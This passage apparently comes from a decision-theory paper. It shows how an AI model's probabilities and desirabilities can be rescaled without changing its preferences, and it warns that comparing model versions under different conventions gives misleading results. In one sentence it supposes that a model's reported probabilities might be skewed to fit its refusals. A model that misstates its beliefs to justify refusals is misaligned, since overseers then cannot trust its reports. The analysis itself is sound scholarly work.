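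Suppose the neighbor's illness has a probability of 0.05 and a desirability of −20, on a scale where learning something already known counts as 0. An analyst can multiply the probability of every fully specified outcome by 1 + 0.02 × its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. The factor for the illness is 0.6, so its probability becomes 0.03 and its desirability −33.3. The new probabilities add up to 1, and as long as every outcome's desirability is above −50, the assistant's preferences among all prospects stay the same. Choosing between the two descriptions is then partly a matter of convention.

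An interpretationist can accept this and reply that the convention has limits. If a model's choices and reports fail Yamin and colleagues' tests, no set of utilities can make those reports the beliefs behind its choices, whatever convention the analyst prefers. Counting more kinds of behavior as evidence, such as answers to suppositions and choices with stated odds, rules out more descriptions. Smolin and Wilder take the scale from the probabilities the model states, which is reasonable, but someone who thinks a model's reports are skewed to fit its refusals would reject that choice.

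The developer must at least use the same convention for both versions. If one analyst describes the earlier version with a probability of 0.05 and a value of −20 for the harm, and another describes the later version with 0.03 and −33.3, the probability will appear to have fallen by 40% and the harm to have become two-thirds worse, even though the assistant's preferences never changed.
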